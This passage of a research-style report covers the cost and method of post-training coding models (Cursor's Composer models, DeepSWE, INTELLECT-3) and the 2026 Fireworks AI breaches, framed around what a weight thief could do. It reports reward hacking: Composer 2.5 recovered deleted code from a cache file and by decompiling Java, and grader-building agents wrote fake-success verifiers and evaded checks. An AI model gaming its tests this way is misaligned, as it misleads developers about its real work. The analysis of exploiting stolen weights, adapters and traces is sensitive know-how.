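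Some outside evidence supports a large gain on practical work. Synopticon Research, an anonymous site, cites a public test of programming with Next.js, a framework for building websites, in which Kimi K2.5 scored 19% and Composer 2 scored 76%. Composer 2 reached 95% when it could consult the framework's documentation, so some of what it still lacked was information found there. Some of what Cursor's training added may also have been such information, but the site does not give Kimi's score with the documentation.

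Cursor also found that the average score and the best-of-K score, which counts only the best of K attempts at each task, rose together during reinforcement learning. Best-of-K is the same as pass@k when every attempt is either right or wrong. Yue and colleagues had found that base models overtook their trained versions when both had many attempts. Cursor's team argues that its own training increased the range of correct solutions the model can produce, as well as making familiar ones more frequent.

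The result does not settle that question, because both scores also rise when training only makes rare successes more frequent. A better test would give the model as it was before reinforcement learning many more attempts and see whether it caught up. The result does show that Composer 2 did not lose so much variety that repeated attempts became less useful.

### What it cost

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the starting model and the rest went into Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot. Robinson was answering criticism that Composer 2 was just Kimi with a little extra training, so he had a reason to stress Cursor's contribution, and no outsider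 has checked the figure. But it agrees with Cassano's account of continued pretraining at nearly the scale of pretraining, followed by very large-scale reinforcement learning.

For Composer 2.5, released on 18 May 2026, several outlets put Cursor's share at 85%. The figure comes from a chart in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, not from the post's text. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reads the chart as 85% for Cursor and 7.5% each for Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. gentic.news and Handy AI also give 85%, but they rely on the same post, so they don't independently confirm the figure.

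The number is at least consistent with Robinson's. Both models started from the same Kimi weights, so the compute used to train those weights should be the same. Cursor's training would then have used 75/25 = 3 times that amount for Composer 2 and 85/15 ≈ 5.7 times for Composer 2.5, nearly twice as much. BestHub infers that most of the model's ability comes from Cursor's training, but shares of compute cannot show this. Kimi K2.5 already scored 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual before Cursor's training.

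Cursor has not published a price. Cassano said that the company has tens of thousands of GPUs, some of which serve customers. At the $2 per GPU-hour that the Weibo group assumed for VibeThinker-1.5B, 10,000 GPUs would cost

10,000 × 24 × 30 × $2 = $14.4 million

for a 30-day month, and Cursor did its continued pretraining on B300s, which are newer and more expensive. This is only a guide to the scale, since neither the length of the run nor the number of GPUs it used is public. Composer 2 clearly belongs in a different class from the runs that cost under $10,000.

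*Composer 2 Technical Report* lists a research team of 54 people, including Niklas Muennighoff, the lead author of s1, a model whose training took 7 GPU-hours. The team wrote much of its own low-level software, partly so that it could train in 4-bit and 8-bit precision. A faster but less exact form of division made 4-bit training collapse after roughly a hundred steps, though it caused no trouble in 8-bit training. Such faults are hard to foresee, and finding them takes experienced staff and failed training runs.

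Cursor ran the training sessions on Anyrun, a platform it had already built for its commercial agents. Each session gets a separate virtual machine with a full set of programming tools and a browser. One Anyrun cluster can start more than 500 machines a second and manage hundreds of thousands, and Cassano said that the training might suddenly need 100,000. Anyrun can also save a session's state partway through, so a crash does not lose all the work. Cursor bought no tasks from vendors because GitHub has so many working projects, though turning them into usable environments takes a lot of work.

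Cursor eased the hardware problem by spreading the run across the world, using GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four. Updating the weights requires one large cluster with very fast connections, which is hard to find. The sessions can run on smaller clusters, so Cursor ran them elsewhere, including on GPUs that normally served its customers when demand was low. Every site needed the latest version of the model, which is about a terabyte in size. Each update changes the weights only slightly, so Cursor sent just the changes, compressed to a few gigabytes.

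Fireworks, whose breaches in 2026 exposed Cursor's traces, ran the model during these sessions. It already had efficient software for serving Kimi, and Dzhulgakov spent several months working closely with Cursor's team. Cassano said that Cursor could have built its own serving software but preferred to use its engineers on training. Cursor therefore paid for expert help to run a model whose architecture was public, even though it had tens of thousands of GPUs and 54 researchers.

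Cursor also benefited from having customers, who showed it which tasks mattered. Cassano said that Cursor updated its model every few hours based on signs of whether users were happy with its work. A thief who plans to use a model privately has no comparable source of feedback.

A smaller effort might still capture part of the gain. In Cassano's experience, reinforcement learning improves a model very quickly at first, then needs a lot of compute for each further gain. This is his personal theory, and Cursor has not published scores for a short run on Kimi, so nobody can tell from this case how much $100,000 or $1 million would have achieved. Someone who cared about only one codebase and a few kinds of task would also need far less varied training than Cursor did.

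### Composer 2.5 and the move to a new model

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. In one method, an agent removes a feature from a working program that has a large set of tests. The model must then rebuild the feature, and the tests check the result. Harder tasks also led to more ingenious cheating. In one case, the model used a leftover cache file to work out what the deleted code had looked like. In another, it recovered the missing information by decompiling a Java file.

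Cursor also found a way to correct single mistakes in long sessions, where one bad step hardly affects the final reward. Suppose the model tries to use a tool that does not exist. The trainer inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records the model's probabilities for its next tokens. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it. The model serves as its own teacher, so the method would also suit a thief who has no stronger model to train the stolen one.

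Digital Applied's *Composer 2.5* (2026) lists gains over Composer 2 of about 11 points on CursorBench, 6 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 7 on Terminal-Bench. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 on a newer, harder version of CursorBench, on which Composer 2 would score about 52 instead of the 61.3 it scored on the older version. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 reached 79.8%, 6.8 points above Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5, so the further training clearly improved the model even against this stricter baseline.

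Composer 2.5 scored close to the best models of the time in independent coding tests. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the newsletter The Batch, reports an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiled from three coding tests. Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's harness, against 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5, each at a high setting in its own developer's harness. It beat both models when they ran in Cursor's harness. An average task cost $0.44 with the fast version of Composer 2.5 and $4.14 with Opus 4.7 at its highest setting.

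By then, Cursor had decided to stop building on other companies' weights. In April 2026 SpaceX had obtained the right to buy it for $60 billion. When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total computing. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026) reported that in June Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, described a model with 1.5 trillion weights trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Cursor wrote in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the model was trained jointly with SpaceXAI. The acquisition was complete by 14 August, according to Cursor (2026). Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor became Grok Build on 30 November.

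Composer 2.5 had just made large gains from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, so the change does not mean that they could not be improved further. Cassano had said earlier that Cursor started from an open model because it was the quickest way to give users something useful, and that he hoped later versions would be Cursor's own. SpaceX's GPUs gave Cursor enough compute to train its own model.

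## INTELLECT-3 and DeepSWE: the tasks and graders that reinforcement learning needs

When Cursor trained Composer 2, it already had a coding product, customers and a platform that could run hundreds of thousands of programming sessions. Two projects from 2025, DeepSWE and INTELLECT-3, started without a coding product and relied mainly on public tasks. Both published their methods in detail, which makes it easier to judge the claim, important for stolen weights, that further training is limited less by the weights than by the supply of good tasks and reliable graders.

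### What a coding environment contains

The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university laboratory in Abu Dhabi, divides a coding task into four parts:

- a snapshot of a software project, taken just before its developers made some change
- a sandbox, which is an isolated installation where the project and its tests run
- a text that describes the change without revealing the solution
- a verifier, usually a set of tests that the model cannot see

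Most such tasks start from a pull request on GitHub, a change that someone proposed and the project's developers accepted. The accepted change serves as a reference solution, which the model never sees. The builder uses it to check the verifier, which must fail on the original code and pass once the reference solution is in place. Many environments also include tests that passed before the change and must still pass afterwards, to catch fixes that break something else. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2026) describes a collection in which the median task has two tests that must go from failing to passing and 68 that must keep passing.

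During reinforcement learning, every rollout gets a fresh copy of the sandbox. The model works there until it submits its code or reaches a limit. The tests then run, and the rollout typically earns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. The training rule is the same as for mathematics problems.

Small mistakes in an environment can spoil the training. The project's saved history may contain the solution, so the K2 Team deleted that history. In about 15% of pull requests, the starting point recorded on GitHub was not the version that the developer had changed. The team also trained its model on example sessions in which every project was in a folder called /workspace. When a later test put the project elsewhere, the model kept looking for /workspace. On tasks that did not name the right folder, it needed twice as many commands, and its pass rate fell by 40%.

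### DeepSWE

DeepSWE used existing tasks. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) had built 8,135 of them from commits, the individual saved changes in a project's history. Commits are plentiful, but many have no tests or bug report, so a language model wrote the missing tests and then used the failing tests to write a matching bug report. Models trained on 400 example sessions based on these synthetic reports solved 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems from public Python projects, compared with 28.0% for models trained on 400 sessions based on real reports.

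*DeepSWE* (2025) describes a training run by Together AI and Agentica, the group behind DeepScaleR. They used about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks, none from projects that appear in SWE-bench Verified. They started from Qwen3-32B, a finished model that could already reason at length, and trained it only with reinforcement learning. At each step the model made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, so 512 sandboxes ran in parallel. An attempt earned a reward only if its code passed a selection of the tests within five minutes.

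Some attempts reached a correct fix by chance, then continued with aimless edits until they ran out of time or steps. Rewarding these attempts also rewarded the aimless edits, and training eventually collapsed, so the team excluded every attempt that hit a limit.

The run took six days on 64 H100s:

64 × 6 × 24 = 9,216 GPU-hours.

At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $18,000, or $4 per task, not counting the CPUs that ran the sandboxes. After 200 steps, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2% with one attempt per problem. A 19-point gain on 500 problems is far too large to be chance. Some of the gain may come from practice with the harness, as with Composer 2, because the model used the same four tools in training and testing.

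The announcement's headline score of 59% required 16 attempts at each problem and a separate system to choose among them. These figures are now out of date. Even in July 2025, the 24-billion-weight Devstral-Small scored 46.6% with a single attempt, according to Together AI's own table.

Together AI also points out that DeepSWE beat models trained on the recorded work of stronger models, but this does not show that reinforcement learning is the better method. The R2E-Gym group's model, trained by SFT on sessions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 34.4%, but it started from an older Qwen model that scored 7.0%.

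Two failed experiments are more informative. In one, the team replaced the R2E-Gym tasks with tasks from two other collections, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym. The model improved little, and it often failed all its attempts at a task, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. In the other, the team trained Qwen3-32B on sessions from Claude before reinforcement learning. It tried four versions, and none had improved after 100 steps. Changing either the tasks or the starting weights could make a run fail. The team gave few details of either experiment, so this is only informal evidence.

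### INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect, an American company that develops open training software, worked on a larger scale. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an MoE base model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It has 106 billion weights and uses 12 billion of them per token. SFT came first, on about 217 billion tokens of public examples, many of them with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. A shorter round of SFT taught the model to use tools. Reinforcement learning then covered six kinds of task:

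| Domain | Tasks | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 29,300 | A program and a language model check the answer |
| Mathematics | 21,200 | A program compares answers, and a language model rechecks those it rejects |
| Logic puzzles and games | 11,600 | A separate program for each of 29 kinds |
| Programming problems | 8,600 | Up to 15 test cases per problem |
| Web research | 2,200 | 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one |
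| Software engineering | over 20,000 prepared sandboxes | The project's own tests |

Most of the problems came from existing public collections, but they were not ready to use. The program that graded mathematics rejected a noticeable share of correct answers, so a second model had to recheck the rejected answers. To remove easy problems before training, the team had a 4-billion-weight Qwen model attempt most of the problems 8 or 16 times. During training, the software stopped using any problem that INTELLECT-3 solved on every attempt.

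SFT, reinforcement learning and the trial runs together occupied a cluster of 512 H200s for two months. If every GPU ran throughout, that comes to about 737,000 GPU-hours, or $1.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour. One step of reinforcement learning used 4,096 rollouts and took 480 GPUs about 25 minutes. Nearly three quarters of those GPUs produced rollouts, and the rest updated the weights.

Senghaas and colleagues compared the result with GLM-4.5-Air, the finished model that Z.ai had made from the same base:

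| Test | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.6 | 90.8 | +6.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 82.0 | 88.0 | +6.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 61.5 | 69.3 | +7.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73.3 | 74.4 | +1.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 13.3 | 14.6 | +1.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 73.9 | 81.9 | +8.0 |

Outsiders using mostly public tasks thus got somewhat better results than the developer did with its own post-training. The comparison doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the SFT examples also transferred skills from DeepSeek-R1 and the table has no score for the base model. The model was also trained to repair software projects and search the web, but none of the six tests covers either skill. Scores were still rising when the run ended, so the team had not exhausted its tasks.

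### Why good tasks may be the bottleneck

The leading laboratories consider tasks worth a lot of money. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build environments. The FAQ also cites a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Anthropic may not have spent that much, but the sum is comparable to the cost of training a leading model.

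SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, argues that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement came from post-training. If so, a developer with enough good tasks can greatly improve a model whose weights it already has.

An expensive task can make sense because computing costs even more. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* imagines a model that makes 64 attempts at a task, uses 500,000 tokens in each and pays $15 per million tokens:

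64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480.

If the developer uses the task in five runs, the computing costs $2,400 in total, so it makes little sense to save a few dollars by buying a poor task. Mechanize has an interest in selling expensive tasks, and its assumptions are generous. DeepSWE's computing cost only $4 per task, because its model was small and its attempts were few and short. Still, Mechanize's argument holds for long tasks on large models. A buyer who matched its computing estimate by paying $2,400 per task would need $2.4 million for a thousand tasks, more than the estimated cost of all the computing for INTELLECT-3.

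Faro and colleagues and Cursor both found that a large collection may also contain few tasks of the right difficulty, and that those tasks become too easy as the model learns.

Faulty graders can do more damage than unsuitable tasks. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task that it cannot solve honestly, and one attempt passes by tampering with the tests. The average reward is 0.125, so the cheating attempt has an advantage of 0.875 and each honest one has −0.125. Training then pushes the model towards cheating and away from honest work. A grader that is too strict can also penalize correct work. If two of eight attempts are correct but the grader accepts only one, the other gets −0.125, the same as a wrong one.

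Barber and Denain's industry interviewees named this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, as a top concern. Developers now look for it before they train. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the model's developers test their graders adversarially. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developers had an agent try to cheat on their tasks and discarded every task where it succeeded.

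### Public collections and tasks made by models

The main reply is that tasks are becoming abundant. Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, a public site where anyone can share an environment as a package that works with the company's training software. People had published more than 500 environments there within a few months, according to Senghaas and colleagues, in fields including theorem proving, law, finance and tax. INTELLECT-3 used only a small part of the collection. The number of packages is a poor measure of their quality, and one package may hold a handful of tasks while another holds tens of thousands.

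Public tasks can support some useful training. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-billion-weight model on public data for mathematics, code, logic, instruction following and calls to software functions. Training the selected version took about 36 hours on 64 H100s, or roughly $4,600 at $2 per GPU-hour, excluding the runs that tested other data mixtures. The model improved on mathematics, science and code, and its answers became 30–50% shorter. It had more room to improve because it had not previously been trained with reinforcement learning.

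Models can also produce new tasks very cheaply. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reversed the usual order of work by first installing a project whose tests passed and then introducing bugs into it. A model rewrote functions or undid old pull requests, and a simple program deleted loops or changed operators. The researchers kept only the bugs that broke at least one existing test, which were about half of the total, and the original code served as the solution.

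The result was 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's work. That is less than three cents per task, but the price included written reports for only about 10,000 of the bugs. Solving the tasks cost more than making them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models made 17,906 attempts with a limit of $2 each, which may have cost up to $36,000 in total. SFT on 5,016 of the successful attempts raised a 32-billion-weight Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8% to 40.2%.

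Yet these were among the tasks that DeepSWE's team found too hard for reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible because SFT can use a task that only the teacher solves, while reinforcement learning needs the student to solve it sometimes. A stronger student might well learn from the same collection.

Projects in 2026 produced far more tasks. Zhao and colleagues used three kinds of agent to install projects, write tests and write task descriptions, and obtained 100,000 checked tasks from 6 million pull requests. SFT on sessions from DeepSeek-V3.2 then raised a small Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22% to 60%, according to the paper's introduction, though the abstract gives the final score as 64%. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 tasks that Alibaba made, and *GLM-5* (2026) describes over 10,000 environments that Z.ai built in nine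 programming languages.

Large sets of tasks still need to be checked. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a study of artificial websites, only 48.6% of the tasks a language model first wrote could be completed. Three rounds of automatic repair raised the share to 90.7%. Training on the unrepaired tasks worked poorly because many failures were caused by the environment and provided no information about the quality of the model's work.

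Checking also accounts for most of the price. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports that a reinforcement learning task cost $4.36 and took 16 minutes to produce on average, including repeated tests of the verifier. An SFT task, which had no verifier and was judged by a language model, cost $0.86 and took five minutes. For tasks that involve operating desktop software, *SCALECUA* (2026) reports about $1 per accepted task. At $4.36 each, 10,000 tasks would cost less than $44,000, which a small team may be able to afford.

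The more serious problem is that a model may cheat while it builds the grader. The K2 Team had an agent, running on an open Qwen model, write both the sandbox and the verifier. The agent often wrote a script that reported success without running real tests, which was much easier. The team added automatic checks for known tricks, but agents got around those too. The team then had another model read each verifier and confirm that its result came from real tests and differed between the original and corrected code. About 64,000 environments passed validation, and the team rated 38,000 of them good enough to train on.

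Those 38,000 environments came from open models and public code, so a strong model and careful checks can replace much of the human labour, but engineers are still needed to notice when a verifier always reports success.

### Work that a program cannot grade

Code and mathematics are easy to check, which is a large part of why they dominate the public cases. Some office work is nearly as easy. If the task is to change a flight booking, a verifier can inspect the database afterwards. *K2-Horizon* describes a pipeline that builds such databases and the tools to operate them. The pipeline keeps a task only if the verifier rejects the database's state before a correct solution and accepts its state after. *SCALECUA*'s tasks also come with a small program that checks the outcome.

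*EnvSched* (2026) lists other automatically built collections for tool use, with between 85 and 1,000 environments each. *CrossEnv* (2026) combined 100 environments with one another to produce 51,566 candidate tasks. Building the environments took only about 4,000 tokens per candidate, not counting the writing and checking of the final tasks.

It is much harder to check whether a legal memo is sound or a sales presentation is persuasive. The slide-making environment for GLM-5 checks layout, which a program can measure, but a well-spaced slide may still make a bad argument. The K2 Team's two pipelines for office files used other models to produce about 484,000 worked examples for the student model to imitate. Only some of the tasks, such as reconciling figures in a spreadsheet, had one correct answer that code could confirm.

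The usual substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. The developers of MiMo-V2.6 use rubrics for general tasks. A rubric is cheap to apply, but a model trained against it will learn whatever the grader scores highly, including mistakes the grader misses. Human raters in the LLaMA experiments mistook ChatGPT's confident style for knowledge, and a grading model can make the same error thousands of times in one run. A team would need experts to check the grader regularly, and a better model does not make their time cheaper. Barber and Denain found that demand was growing quickly for environments based on business work, such as filing reports or using Salesforce, and that builders had trouble expanding without losing quality.

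The bottleneck claim is therefore mostly right for work that needs expert judgement, but too strong for code and mathematics. Anyone can get many tasks in those two fields, and the hard part is finding tasks that suit the model and graders that it cannot exploit.

### What a thief would have to build

A thief can use a stolen frontier model to build training environments, a task it should be well suited to. The K2 Team and Zhao and colleagues relied partly on open models, and a stronger model should write better tests and spot more faulty ones. Some of the training software is also public. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* describes code that trains GLM-5 on programming tasks, although the thief would have to adapt it to the stolen model's undocumented architecture.

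A thief who takes the model's weights does not get the owner's training environments, or the records of which tasks helped, which graders failed and how the model learned to cheat. Public collections of environments are a poor replacement, because their builders tuned many for weaker models and the owner has probably already trained the model on many GitHub tasks.

Tasks that are too hard for the available models are difficult to validate. Beam's developers discarded any task that a strong model failed in every attempt, while admitting that such a task might be valid. A thief whose best solver is the stolen model can't easily tell a valuable hard task from a broken one. Tasks made from real code changes partly avoid this problem, since the reference solution proves that the tests can pass, but the instructions may still lack the information needed to find that solution.

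Making a stolen model work well on one private codebase is a more realistic goal. SWE-smith works on any Python project with good tests, and it produced an average of 381 tasks per project with about seven minutes of manual installation work on each. It could therefore produce many relevant tasks with little manual work, including tasks the original developer had never seen. Yang and colleagues found that they could specialise a model in particular projects with only a small loss in performance elsewhere, but they used a much weaker model, so how much a frontier model would gain is unknown.

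Realistic examples of what users want are harder to get. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek built coding environments from public GitHub projects and the coding sessions of its employees and outside partners. It kept the sessions with very complex tasks and those where the model had done badly, which the model is most likely to learn from. A thief who takes only the weights does not have these sessions.

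## The 2026 Fireworks AI breaches: customer data and partial weights

In October 2026, intruders at the hosting company Fireworks AI took parts of customers' datasets, records of real coding sessions, and chat transcripts, which a thief with only a model's weights would lack. They also accessed some incomplete model weights. Fireworks runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers and also trains models, and it helped train Cursor's Composer 2. No public statement describes the theft of a complete model.

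### Two intrusions in one month

Fireworks found on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder had reached environment variables in a limited number of customer accounts. These are settings that a program reads when it runs. Evaluation jobs on Fireworks used them to store API keys and tokens, which work like passwords for other services. Fireworks said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or live requests.

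The intruder did more damage after the discovery. Uber told state regulators that someone used compromised credentials on 7 October to reach its images of driving licences and the text extracted from them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026), which covers a former driver's lawsuit. Uber's alerts never fired because Fireworks' systems accepted the credentials and permitted the transfers. The suit's claims that Fireworks was negligent are only allegations so far.

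The second intrusion began on 23 October, when attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they reached those machines through the provider and ran an unauthorised workload, which exposed more customer data, as Greig reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day and saw no successful entry into its customer-facing systems after 25 October, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*.

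On 9 November, Fireworks published a much wider account, after the security company Palo Alto Networks helped it investigate. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes Fireworks's finding that the first intrusion had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. A month earlier, the company had said it had seen no evidence that anyone had touched models or datasets. Such an early statement is therefore weak evidence that a thief took no weights.

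### What the intruders reached

Fireworks and its customers have confirmed the following:

| Material | Disclosed by | Stated extent |
|---|---|---|
| Names, descriptions and dates of customers' stored resources | Fireworks | No count given |
| Billing addresses, invoices and usage | Fireworks | No payment card numbers |
| Secrets, parts of datasets, incomplete weights | Fireworks | A limited set of accounts |
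| Coding-agent traces | Cursor | Fewer than 0.05% of users |
| AI chat transcripts | Notion | Fewer than 1% of workspaces |
| Driving licence data | Uber | 7,870 people in three states by 15 November |

Fireworks says it has no evidence that prompts or outputs leaked from its service for running models. By default, that service and its main training software keep none of the data that passes through them, according to 杨. The company temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for some kinds of training.

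Cursor's loss is the most relevant to post-training. In *An update on our recent security incident*, dated 13 November, Cursor explains that it had given Fireworks a key to a read-only storage bucket it used to share data. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker copied data from the bucket. The bucket held a limited number of coding-agent traces (records of what an agent did in a session), mostly from 2025. All came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor had permission to train on the traces.

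Notion, which makes software for documents and notes, learned in stages what data had been exposed. On 2 November, Fireworks told the company that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data from Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruders might have accessed customer data too. The final set of exposed data, confirmed on 8 November, included chat transcripts that Notion had used to show customers how they were using its AI, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). Most transcripts had no label identifying the writer or workspace, and none contained the results of tool calls, such as the text of a page the assistant had looked up.

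The claim that the second intrusion involved tens of thousands of files comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg. Fireworks linked a cybercriminal group to the early October intrusion, but Claims Journal reports that the company did not say who carried out the second. Even so, news reports often attribute the whole affair to one group. David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the losses at Uber, Cursor and Notion.

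The phrase "incomplete models" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the intruder got only some of a model's files, or that the customer had not finished training the model. Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, describes the weights as "unfinished", and 杨 uses a Chinese word with the same meaning. Both paraphrased the same bulletin, so their agreement does not show which meaning is correct. Fireworks has not said how large the models were, which open models they came from or how much of each the intruder reached.

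### No public evidence of training

The published accounts, which run to 22 November, do not describe anyone training a model on the stolen material. The only documented use of the Cursor traces was to obtain API credentials, which Cursor had failed to remove from a small number of them. The attacker used these credentials to get into some of Cursor's business software and gained access to archived source code, customer support data and summaries of agent conversations. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to put malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's extension marketplace. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one.

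This behaviour fits the motive Fireworks describes. It says the group sells stolen access to language models, a crime known as LLMjacking. The criminals steal keys to a company's AI accounts and resell the use of them, and the company gets the bill. Google's security teams have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total at a single organisation, according to Greig. Criminals can sell a stolen key at once, without the time and computing they would need to make money from a stolen dataset.

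The motive makes it less likely that the group trained a model itself, but it does not show what happened to the data afterwards. Google also found that some of these criminals specialise in breaking in and leave the selling to others. A buyer with different skills could train on the datasets, perhaps without any outward sign. Stan reported on 15 November that no group had claimed the theft.

### Analysis: the value of incomplete weights and adapters

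Neither Fireworks nor its customers have said how useful the material would be for post-training. Any estimate is therefore an inference from how models work and the results of public training runs, and it assumes nothing about what this group did.

If "incomplete" means that files are missing, the weights may be useless. An ordinary model passes every token through its layers in order, and a missing block of layers breaks the chain. An MoE model has the same problem in a less obvious form. Suppose 5% of the experts are missing and each token uses eight in every layer, as in Kimi K2.5. If the model uses all its experts equally often, the chance that a token needs none of the missing ones in a given layer is

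0.95⁸ ≈ 66%.

Across 60 such layers, a token uses 480 experts, and the chance that none of them is missing is 0.95⁴⁸⁰, or about one in 49 billion. Nearly every token would need a missing expert in at least one layer. Software could substitute the next-best expert, so the model might get worse without failing completely, but nobody could predict how much worse without testing it.

Missing files matter less when the stolen model was fine-tuned from a public one. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the public model's layers might replace the missing ones well enough for the model to run. The Miqu merges, which interleaved layers from two Llama 2 derivatives, suggest that closely related models are compatible to some degree. The repaired model would lack any changes the customer's training had made to the missing layers.

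Unfinished weights could be worth much more, because a copy saved partway through training is a complete model that anyone with suitable software can run. Federico Cassano of Cursor found that reinforcement learning improves a model quickly at first and then more slowly, so a copy from the middle of such a run may already have most of the benefit. A copy from the middle of continued pretraining is less valuable, because the model may not yet have had the instruction tuning that makes it useful.

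A LoRA adapter is small but can hold nearly everything a customer paid for. The public statements do not mention adapters, though a customer who tunes an open-weight model with LoRA ends up with one. In the earlier example of a 7,168 by 7,168 matrix, a rank-16 adapter had about 0.45% as many numbers as the original. If that proportion held throughout a model with 32 billion weights, the adapter would have

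32 billion × 0.0045 = 144 million numbers.

The adapter's weights take up 288 MB at 2 bytes each, compared with 64 GB for the model. Anyone can download the public model, so a thief who has the adapter needs nothing else to reproduce the customer's version. The thief also avoids the cost of preparing examples and of failed training runs.

An adapter is also more likely than a whole model to be still usable when parts are missing. If the part for one layer is missing, that layer uses the public weights, so the model still runs but loses some of its new skill. The remaining changes may work badly without the missing ones, since training adjusted them together.

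Still, most adapters would have few buyers. A model that sorts one company's support tickets, for example, is of little use to anyone else. Training also adapts a model to the software it works with, as it did with Composer 2 and Cursor's tools, so a thief without that software would lose part of the benefit of the training. An adapter for an open model also would not work on a stolen frontier model, because its matrices fit only the model it was trained on.

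### Analysis: datasets, coding traces and transcripts

A dataset written for one model can also train another, so someone with stolen frontier weights could use it directly. Even part of a dataset might help, since s1 got a large gain from 1,000 examples and LIMA used the same number to turn LLaMA into a good chatbot.

But both teams chose their examples carefully, and a stolen fragment is more like a random sample. In the s1 experiments, 1,000 random examples produced less than half the gain from the 1,000 selected ones, though the test had only 30 problems. The examples must also teach the model something new. Further general instruction data did little for Miqu, but a few thousand expert answers about an obscure industrial process might teach even a very strong model something.

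Coding traces have two possible uses. The simpler one is SFT, which trains a model to imitate the recorded agent. This can work with little data, and 400 sessions were enough in the R2E-Gym experiments. Those sessions came with tests, but a real user's trace may not show whether the code worked. SWE-smith used only successful attempts for training, and a thief could not easily filter Cursor's traces in the same way.

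Another problem is that most of Cursor's traces date from 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then. Training a stolen frontier model to imitate these traces would probably make the model worse. They could be more useful for training a small model that is still learning to work as an agent.

The requests in the traces are more useful for training a strong model than the agent's replies. They show what programmers ask for, including the vague instructions and changes of mind that public collections mostly lack. DeepSeek built training environments partly from such sessions, but doing the same with stolen traces would take much more work, because a trace may show only the files that the agent opened. The thief would have to rebuild the rest of the project and its tests, which may be impossible for private projects.

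Cursor's archived source code, if the attacker kept a copy, may therefore be a better source of training data than the traces. SWE-smith's method of planting bugs might work on those projects if they still run and have good tests, although the resulting tasks would mostly teach a model about Cursor's own software.

Notion's transcripts could supply realistic requests for office work, which are harder to find than coding tasks. A thief could discard the assistant's original answers and have a better model write new ones. Without tool results, though, many chats would refer to pages the thief cannot see. The transcripts also come with no scores or verifiers, so someone would have to decide which answers were good.

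## Mind Lab, Orbit and Kimi K3: the hardware for tuning trillion-parameter models

A stolen frontier model probably has hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, far more than most models in the cheap public runs. Several groups have run reinforcement learning on open models of that size, using between 8 and 224 GPUs. Much of the difference in GPU count comes from memory needs, which depend particularly on whether the trainer updates every weight or only an adapter.

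### Memory for a trillion weights

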